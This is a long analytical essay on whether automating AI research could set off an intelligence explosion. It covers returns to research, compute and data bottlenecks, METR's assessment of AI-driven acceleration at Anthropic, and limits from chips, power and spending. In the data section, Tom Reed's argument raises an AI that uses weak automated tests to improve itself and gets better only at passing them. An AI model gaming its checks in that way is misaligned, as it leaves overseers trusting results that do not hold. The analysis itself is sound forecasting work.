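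A loop that can't sustain itself still speeds up progress. If each gain in efficiency leads to another 0.2 times as large, the gains add up to 1.25 times the first one. If the ratio is 0.56, as 9% per point implies, they add up to 2.3 times the first. Naam accepts that progress will be very fast and expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but he doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

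The loop could also strengthen suddenly as people's share of the work shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes software that lets the same chips do more AI research from software that lets AI do tasks only people could do before. Suppose research requires a hundred tasks, and people do the ten that AI can't. If AI learns five of those, the same people can spend twice as long on each of the rest, so research could go about twice as fast. A runaway could therefore begin before full automation if AI kept taking over human tasks quickly enough. But this model deliberately leaves out limits on computing power.

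AI could fail to set off a runaway if it is good at improving only some parts of its software. Say that two steps in training a model each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider it very likely, because AI will probably be better at some parts of the job than others.

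### Experiments need chips

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, but the simplest version of the loop treats researchers as the only input. If a company had a million automated researchers and no extra chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

How much this would slow them depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Here is what happens to total research effort when the number of researchers rises but computing power for experiments stays the same, if the two start out equally important:

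| Elasticity of substitution | 50 times as many researchers | A million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 times the effort | 2 times |
| 1 | 7 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 16 times | 250,000 times |

With an elasticity below 1, extra researchers soon stop adding to research effort, so a runaway is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of people would then already be making faster and faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider fairly implausible. With an elasticity of exactly 1 and both inputs equally important, *r* must exceed 2. The original condition, that *r* must exceed 1, applies only when the elasticity is above 1.

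Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data on the AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When one input gets cheaper relative to the other, a company uses more of it, and a larger shift means it can more easily replace the other. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, so extra researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

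They then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models. Those models have grown so much that each experiment has become more expensive, even though computing power has become cheaper. Under this assumption, the same data gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers can't replace experiments at all.

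The data can't settle which version is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and the companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much as training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing that year on experiments and 10% on final training runs. That is nine times as much on experiments as on training, rather than a third as much, though the categories may not match exactly.

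Forethought argues that better algorithms ease the shortage of chips because they have also reduced the computing power each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments of the kind it ran before. It can also train each new model faster, which would help with another obstacle, the months that a training run takes. Whitfill and Wu would answer that the best models improve at the same time, so the number of experiments near their level stays the same. The two sides therefore disagree about whether a researcher can learn enough from small experiments. Better researchers might also choose their experiments more carefully, but nobody has measured how much that could help.

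Companies could find out more before any runaway starts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments understate the value of some of the most important discoveries. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps most in large models. So does a "mixture of experts", which saves computing power by using only part of the model for each piece of text. An automated researcher limited to small experiments might test such an idea, see little improvement and drop it.

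Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues show what this could mean in an extreme case, where

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

with *A* for the quality of the algorithms and *T* for the computing power used in training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles the capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising it further does nothing until the developer gets more computing power. In a world like this, a software intelligence explosion would stall after a single doubling.

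But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because their companies kept buying more chips, which gave them less reason to look for ideas that work best with a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues think that automated researchers with no prospect of new chips might look for such ideas and find them, as university laboratories already do to some extent. If so, past progress is a weaker guide than it seems to what is possible with existing hardware.

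### Does AI research resemble mathematics?

Patel expects AI to master work with checkable answers, and he uses mathematics as a precedent for AI research. AI has already solved one famous open problem in mathematics in 88 hours. Patel argued in November 2026 that much AI research rewards the same strengths as mathematics, including persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

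He estimates that each automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because today's AI works at about ten times human speed and an automated researcher wouldn't need nights or weekends off. He also expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more practice problems for reinforcement learning.

But fifty times the work brings less than fifty times the progress. In the table above, it multiplies research effort by 16 if researchers can easily replace experiments, but by less than 2 if they can't. Some results in AI take months of training to confirm, whereas a mathematician can check a proof without a data centre. The comparison with mathematics works best for jobs such as making a program run faster on a chip, where a test gives a clear answer almost at once, and less well for choosing the design of the next large model.

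METR tested how much persistence helps AI agents on a task where results can be checked quickly. Volunteers compete to reduce the time it takes to train NanoGPT, a small language model, and METR gave AI agents money to spend on the same problem. The agents found the first improvements cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human improvements cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain, and people's progress slowed much less as spending rose. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence, but they suggest that AI was good at finding easy improvements and then got stuck, even on a task that fits Patel's description.

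Patel could reply that AI was once stuck in mathematics too. His argument better supports the forecast that AI will become an excellent researcher than any forecast of what happens after that, which depends on *r* and the supply of experiments.

### Chalmers and Thorstad

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers defended the idea of an intelligence explosion with what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. On this view, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can design another at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. As evidence, he argued that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing of importance.

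Thorstad makes two objections to this example. First, it comes from the beginning of computing, when most of the easy improvements were still to be made, so it can't show that returns stay high through many rounds. Second, it conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and Turing's computers couldn't design anything. Both objections seem right. Chalmers needed *r* to stay at 1 or above throughout, and one early success can't establish that.

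Bostrom gave a more detailed argument in 2014. He described the speed of progress as the design effort applied to AI divided by "recalcitrance", or how strongly the problem resists that effort. Progress therefore speeds up only if effort grows faster than recalcitrance. Thorstad finds several of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance plausible but modest in effect. For example, an AI might improve quickly by reading a whole library, but it can do that only once.

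Thorstad's own case relies partly on the burden of proof. He attacks the claim that machines will keep improving at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than humans, perhaps by as much as people exceed mice. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that good reasons to doubt it are enough until someone provides that evidence. This is fair against the strongest predictions. But an intelligence explosion that fitted several years of progress into a few months and then stopped would be much less extraordinary, and his argument is much weaker against it.

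He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks, and concludes that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. But this conclusion depends on the scale used to measure performance. In chess ratings, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem because the strength of their loop depends on how much research the better model can do, which is the same whichever scale they use for capability.

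### A warning from inside the companies

In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, were also among the authors, all of whom wrote in a personal capacity. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they mention tentative extrapolations suggesting AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Once AI reached expert level, a single company might run the equivalent of millions of top human researchers.

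They presented this as something that could happen and that governments should prepare for now. The estimates of *r* support that position, since they fall on both sides of 1. But they don't justify confidence that automation will lead to a runaway, and a workforce of millions would still need computers to run its experiments on. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and skilled forecasters 8%, that the combined growth in computing power and software efficiency would become three times as fast by 2029.

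AI companies have much of the evidence that would narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI, and what share of their technical advances AI produces.

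## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let outside researchers from METR study some of this evidence in its internal records. They wanted to find out how much faster the company's models were improving, and how much of the change came from AI. METR published its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November.

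METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and algorithms, staff surveys, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR's researchers also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic turned down a small number of requests for data. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

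### Twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, where everyone can agree on what a good result looks like. The main published evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. In the spring, Anthropic estimated the earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year, which would put the newer one at about 26.

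The report's 95% confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, applies only to the growth of AECI scores. METR's staff also weighed evidence they couldn't publish, and said they would not be surprised if the true speedup was closer to 1.3 or 3. This wider range is METR's judgement, though thezvi calls it a confidence interval. It's the better guide to how fast the models are improving, because even a precisely measured index can leave out important abilities.

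Anthropic's technical report on an earlier release, Haiku 5.5, gave a speedup of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October, and The Indian Express lists them under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4.

Claude Mythos Preview could have been a single jump or part of a lasting change in the speed of progress, and the unreleased models made a lasting change more likely. The public models alone reasonably suggested a single jump, because Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend but Claude Opus 4.7, which came out afterwards, only 1 point above it. The two explanations are hard to tell apart until several later models arrive.

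Epoch's public index, which covers every developer's released models, shows no similar change since its own speedup in early 2024. METR's and Epoch's findings can both be right, because a company that starts behind can speed up for a while without advancing the frontier, and Epoch can't score unreleased models. But METR's result is about one company, so applying it to the whole industry would be a mistake.

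METR also gave reasons why its estimate might be wrong. The AECI measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much the models have improved at other tasks. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make the past year look faster. If a typical pace for that period were 20% higher, for example, the speedup would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. But METR may have underestimated the current pace if AI has recently taken over more of the research.

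### Where the extra speed came from

A company can improve its models by training them with more computing power. Anthropic used more each year, but METR was confident that Anthropic's training compute had not been growing any faster than before, so compute growth can't explain why progress sped up.

That finding weakens Todd's idea that a burst of extra computing power caused the Mythos jump. He based the idea partly on the model's price, which was about five times its predecessor's. His suggestion that Anthropic was simply catching up remains more plausible, since METR itself worries that the company's earlier growth was unusually slow.

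METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although Infobae notes that METR was very uncertain about the number. The 80% is a share of the added speed, not of the research itself. If Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of that increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives about 1.2 times at the bottom of METR's wider range and 2.1 times at the top. METR thinks other causes played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

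METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next twelve months and saw no evidence of a serious one in algorithms, data, or the computing power for training and experiments. If nothing holds research back, better models could speed it up further, which METR considers a significant risk. But its researchers changed their minds about particular bottlenecks several times as they learned more, and they said they weren't confident in their conclusion. A bottleneck that appears only when research is going five times as fast would also be hard to detect when it's going twice as fast.

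People still run the research. According to METR's account in Boston 25 News, AI still needs human help to contribute much to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon. So far METR has found one increase in speed, but runaway progress would require the pace to keep rising.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

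METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which depended on hidden material, but it admitted that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said the details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a road map" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

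His reasons are plausible, but the cuts make some findings harder to check than others. Outsiders can compare part of the AECI result with the scores of models they can test themselves, but they have no comparable way to check the 80% guess or the claim about bottlenecks. thezvi thinks METR is implying that its hidden case is stronger than its published one. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and its staff disagreed about what it meant.

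### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules for itself, includes a threshold for AI that does AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the speed of progress, so that two years' progress takes one. The doubling counts only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

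In August Anthropic published a risk report saying that the evidence suggested an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed both the public and private versions of the report, and calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. This was consistent with Anthropic's statement, but METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold of 2 by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

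They had good reason to be unsure. METR's central guesses for October imply that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, but the uncertainty easily includes a doubling. The answer also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace both with what the company would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has made without such help. After reading the policy and her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

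Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its stock-market listing prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day before the amendment, Anthropic had written in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet the threshold. The two documents don't conflict, since the amendment is largely a forecast and the technical report describes a single model.

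Counting forecasts is sensible because researchers make improvements months before they appear in a finished model's test scores. A company that waits for the scores will always notice an acceleration late. Anthropic warned investors in October that this might happen, and a week later added that it already had. But Zinner points out that the company didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The filing is therefore weaker evidence about today's pace than METR's measurements. Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis, which could fill in some of these details, but Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision by 12 November.

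### Twelve times as productive

By October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The company's progress has only doubled, which may seem strange if the employees are right.

The answers may be wrong. They came from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, and METR called them very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into them. In an earlier METR experiment, with the AI tools of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. When *wunan's shortform* passed on an earlier Anthropic figure, a median twofold gain among heavy users, a reader refused to believe it because of this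 result. The experiment is old and today's models are far better, but it showed that people can misjudge even whether AI is helping them.

People can also work faster without producing much more of value. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. A programmer using AI might, for example, build a dozen charts that she wouldn't have bothered to make by hand. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

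METR (2026) had already raised the same problem in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with imprecise questions. METR also thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do everything.

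Even a real twelvefold gain would not make progress twelve times as fast. Suppose that researchers and computing power for experiments are equally important, and that each can partly replace the other, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the researchers do 12 times as much work on the same chips, total research effort rises by the square root of 12, or about 3.5 times. Now suppose that half of each year's progress comes from the better software that researchers produce, and half from larger training runs, which grow at the same rate however productive the staff are. The overall pace is then

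0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.2 times the old one

With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers can do less to make up for a shortage of experiments, and the overall gain is smaller:

| Gain in each researcher's output | Overall pace with an elasticity of 1 | Overall pace with an elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 times | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |

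The even split between software and training runs is only an illustration, and the calculation ignores that ideas become harder to find. But it shows that a twofold speedup is about what one might expect from a twelvefold gain. There is also a delay, because much of the work behind the models that METR measured in October was done when employees were reporting smaller gains.

Anthropic has a less subjective measure, the amount of code its staff merge into the company's software. They merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, put this number into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025 and that programs are as concise. If AI writes longer programs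 for the same job, the real gain is smaller. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

### Helping with research and doing it alone

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research AI can do with little help, using an R&D Automation Index that rates each kind of work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works entirely by itself). At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached AL5 in any area.

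Those ratings come from Anthropic itself, which acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate work that AI produced. Still, they fit METR's account. AI that helps with nine tenths of the work can speed up a laboratory considerably before it can do any part of the research alone.

According to OpenAI's records, its agents completed 86% of research tasks without human help when the tasks would take a person under 15 minutes. Naam takes this to mean that the agents can handle tasks of only about 15 minutes at 80% reliability.

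In October, OpenAI's agent succeeded on 46% of tasks of two to four hours. Even at that rate, an agent can save a lot of work. Suppose a researcher has tasks that would each take her three hours. She gives each one to the agent, spends 20 minutes checking the result, and does the task herself if the agent fails. She would average a little under two hours per task, which makes her about one and a half times as fast. She could save more time if the failed attempts were partly usable, and less if the mistakes were hard to spot, but either way she would still have to check the agent's work.

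The same data limit what METR's result can prove. If nobody could use the agents' work without checking it, running a million more agents would mainly create more work to check. Naam's argument also uses OpenAI's data up to October, so METR's report on a different company over the same months doesn't simply replace it.

Research also involves deciding what is interesting and whether the evidence is good enough. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results.

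Two papers are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question are demanding judges of someone else's answer. The failure is also consistent with a large speedup at Anthropic, where researchers choose the questions and can stop an agent heading in the wrong direction. AECI scores wouldn't reveal the weakness, because the index is based on correct answers to problems that someone else has already defined.

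Some of the sceptical evidence is also older than METR's report. Kirgis and colleagues published in July and used publicly available models, while Anthropic's staff had moved to stronger internal ones by October. Todd wrote about the Mythos jump before Anthropic had trained the three models that later provided evidence of a lasting change in speed. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. METR's result is more credible because its researchers didn't expect it.

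Optimists have extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures. Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the figures provide only two data points, which fit many different curves. If the share of research that Claude leads keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100% in early 2028. If it follows an S-curve instead, it will pass 90% as soon as February 2027 and then approach 100% slowly. Even if the share reached 100% at AL4, people would still supervise all of the work.

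Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its successor but might soon be able to. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses such warnings as a familiar sales pitch, now aimed at shareholders, and objects that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for many of the company's claims. METR's assessment partly addresses that objection, because outsiders saw the data, though they couldn't share it.

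Nobody has carried out a comparable study of OpenAI or Google. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that in late November OpenAI published a record of how its models' perplexity has improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text, so a lower figure is better. Unlike a benchmark, it remains useful after models can answer the hardest test questions, and a company that tested every model on the same text could see whether progress was speeding up. But it tracks progress only in the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and much of the recent progress has come from the reinforcement learning that follows.

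## Will chips, electricity, data or money run short first?

METR's finding that nothing seemed likely to hold Anthropic back covered only the next twelve months. The same claim is harder to believe over a longer period, because AI companies depend on supplies that have to grow several-fold every year. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ single steps of arithmetic (FLOP). Training Grok 4 in 2025, the largest run on public record, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

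In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each supply would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest run in FLOP | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000 times |
| Electricity across several US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
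| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays inside the computer | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million times |

Epoch concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible. It expected electricity to run short first and chips second, but did not try to predict whether companies would pay for it.

### Chips and memory

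By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of measurement. That total had tripled in a year. Growth in sales of new computing power has slowed, from sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

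Leading AI developers have increased their computing power faster than the world's supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share would become 40% in about two and a half years and over 80% in five. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as chip factories expand the total supply. To keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even allowing for cheaper chips.

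Memory is already scarce. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chips have to fetch the model's weights from memory. In a model with a trillion weights, each fetch can move 500 gigabytes. Companies share each fetch among hundreds of users, but the chips still spend much of their time waiting for data. In April 2026, Techzine's *Quarterly results* reported that Samsung expected the gap between supply and demand for AI memory to widen in 2027.

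Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand for tokens about tenfold. If both trends continued, demand would nearly triple relative to supply every year. Capacity for the long tasks that AI agents perform has since grown faster, by 4.6-fold in a year according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, but this is still less than half the growth in demand. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. Such a shortage also slows research, because chips being used to serve customers can't run experiments.

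More factories would ease the chip shortage. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* If sales of computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would have the equivalent of more than 800 million H100s by the end of 2029. One company could then use 100 million of them in a single training run, as Epoch assumed in its central estimate for chips. So the shortage is temporary, as long as someone keeps paying for new factories.

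### Electricity

The world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and 485 in 2025, an increase of 17%. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that they would use about 945 in 2030, just under 3% of the world's electricity. Demand would have to grow about 14% a year from its 2025 level to reach that, so it is running slightly ahead of the projection.

The world can generate that much electricity, but AI companies want a great deal of it in a few places. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model in 2024 with equipment that drew up to 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, calculations with shorter numbers to halve the power needed again, and runs to last three times as long, spreading the energy use over more days. Together these changes would reduce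 the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. That is just over 1% of the 477 gigawatts that American power stations produced on average in 2023, but several times what the largest aluminium smelters use.

Amazon built a site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, that can draw about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee now has more computing power. The most power a single site can draw has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued from 1.1 gigawatts, one site would pass 10 gigawatts around mid-2029. In 2024, Epoch considered even 10 gigawatts in one area unlikely by 2030, so either the trend will slow soon or the forecast was too cautious.

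Connecting such a site to the grid is the slow part. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that new transmission lines take four to eight years to build in rich countries, and that grid problems could delay about a fifth of planned data centres. Developers can instead generate power on site with gas turbines or solar panels, or buy it directly from a neighbouring power station. xAI used gas turbines to help get its first Colossus site running in 122 days. But manufacturers of large turbines now have several years of orders to fill, so not every developer can do this quickly.

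High electricity prices would hardly deter AI companies. At $60 per megawatt-hour, running New Carlisle at full power for a year would cost about $580 million, less than 2% of what the site cost to build. A company would lose far more by leaving the chips idle for a year than by paying double for power. Epoch expected power equipment for a large training run to cost about 40% as much as the chips, and thought a company willing to pay could get new power supplies within three to five years.

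Long construction times make it harder to keep growing quickly. A company that quadruples its computing power every year and can build a site in one year has to order four times its present capacity. If building takes three years, it has to order 64 times as much, long before it knows whether the last expansion paid off. Very large sites usually take one to three years, and Meta's Hyperion may take four or five, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

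### Data

Language models are first trained on human writing, and the supply is growing slowly. Epoch estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words in 2024 and would grow by half by 2030. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, the best amount of data rises with the square root of the computation. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so a run using 5,000 times as much computation would ideally use about 71 times as many, or a little over a quadrillion. That is around 800 trillion words, slightly more than the whole indexed web in 2030, including low-quality text. Developers can extend the supply by repeating good text and adding pictures, video and sound.

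AI companies also make their own data. In mathematics, an AI can write many problems and solutions, and a program can keep only those it verifies. For reinforcement learning, companies build simulated workplaces, called environments. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in July 2026, reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers. It also cites guesses that they use about 20% of their computing power to generate more data.

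Current models need so much data partly because they learn inefficiently. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars have needed vastly more.

Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks better learning methods won't solve the problem, because even a perfect learner can't learn without relevant data. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), Reed argues that models get good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs they have nothing to practise on. The web is full of advice on running a company but contains hardly any step-by-step records of someone doing it. Programming is an exception, because the code is itself the work.

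Reed doesn't expect simulations to supply the missing data. Researchers who have never seen a job done can't tell whether their simulation of it is accurate. Some information, such as what customers will buy, doesn't exist until a company offers them something. He also points out that on SWE-bench, a programming test, human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automated graders accept. An AI that used tests like this to improve itself might get better only at passing them.

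Transformer makes a similar argument about AI research, which requires skills such as choosing experiments and coordinating teams. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for AI developers, told the magazine that there are too few experts to design these environments, and that anyone who hurries will "just produce slop".

Tom Davidson replied in September in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, so he and Reed disagree mainly about what would happen afterwards. Davidson distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A model that has learned chess can't play Go, but DeepMind used the same method, AlphaZero, to master both games. The transformer, developed for text, also works for images and sound. Automated researchers in a data centre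 might therefore invent a method that learns other jobs from as few examples as a person needs. If 1,000 people in an occupation then recorded their work for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

Davidson still expects data to slow an intelligence explosion in two ways. Once AI is better than the best experts, it can no longer copy their examples and has to construct better ones itself. And when it invents a new technique, the web won't contain thousands of tutorials and programs that use it, as it did for the techniques today's models learned. He would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. He argues that they would slow every round of improvement by about the same proportion, so each round could still be shorter than the last.

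This depends on poor data slowing every doubling of software efficiency by the same proportion. If returns to research are 1.2 and poor data makes every doubling take 50% longer, each doubling would still take 0.87 times as long as the last, so progress would still accelerate. But if the added difficulty grows by more than about 15% with each doubling, it cancels the acceleration. Davidson gives plausible reasons to expect the proportion to stay fixed, but nobody has measured it.

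Davidson's argument is stronger for AI research than for the rest of the economy. AI companies can watch their own researchers at work and test whether a new method trains a better model. For most other jobs they need other businesses' records, which many guard closely. He expects AI companies to buy the data or to offer each business a private model that its competitors can't use. He guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosion. Reed's objection is much more serious for that forecast, because the relevant people would have to cooperate almost at once.

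### Money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are the four largest American spenders on data centres. They invested about $410 billion in 2025 and planned to invest as much as $725 billion in 2026, an increase of 77%, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza*. By November their plans totalled about $730 billion, including some spending unrelated to AI.

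Here is what happens if their spending keeps rising by 77% a year and American output, about $32 trillion in 2026, grows by 5% a year before inflation is taken out:

| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 2% |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion | 4% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 6% |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion | 11% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 18% |

In 2030, four companies' investment would take up about as large a share of American output as all private investment does now, including houses and factories. The comparison is rough because the companies also build abroad. Their investment over the five years would total about $15 trillion, more than double the cumulative total of roughly $7 trillion through 2030 that The Information derives from a McKinsey projection for the whole industry.

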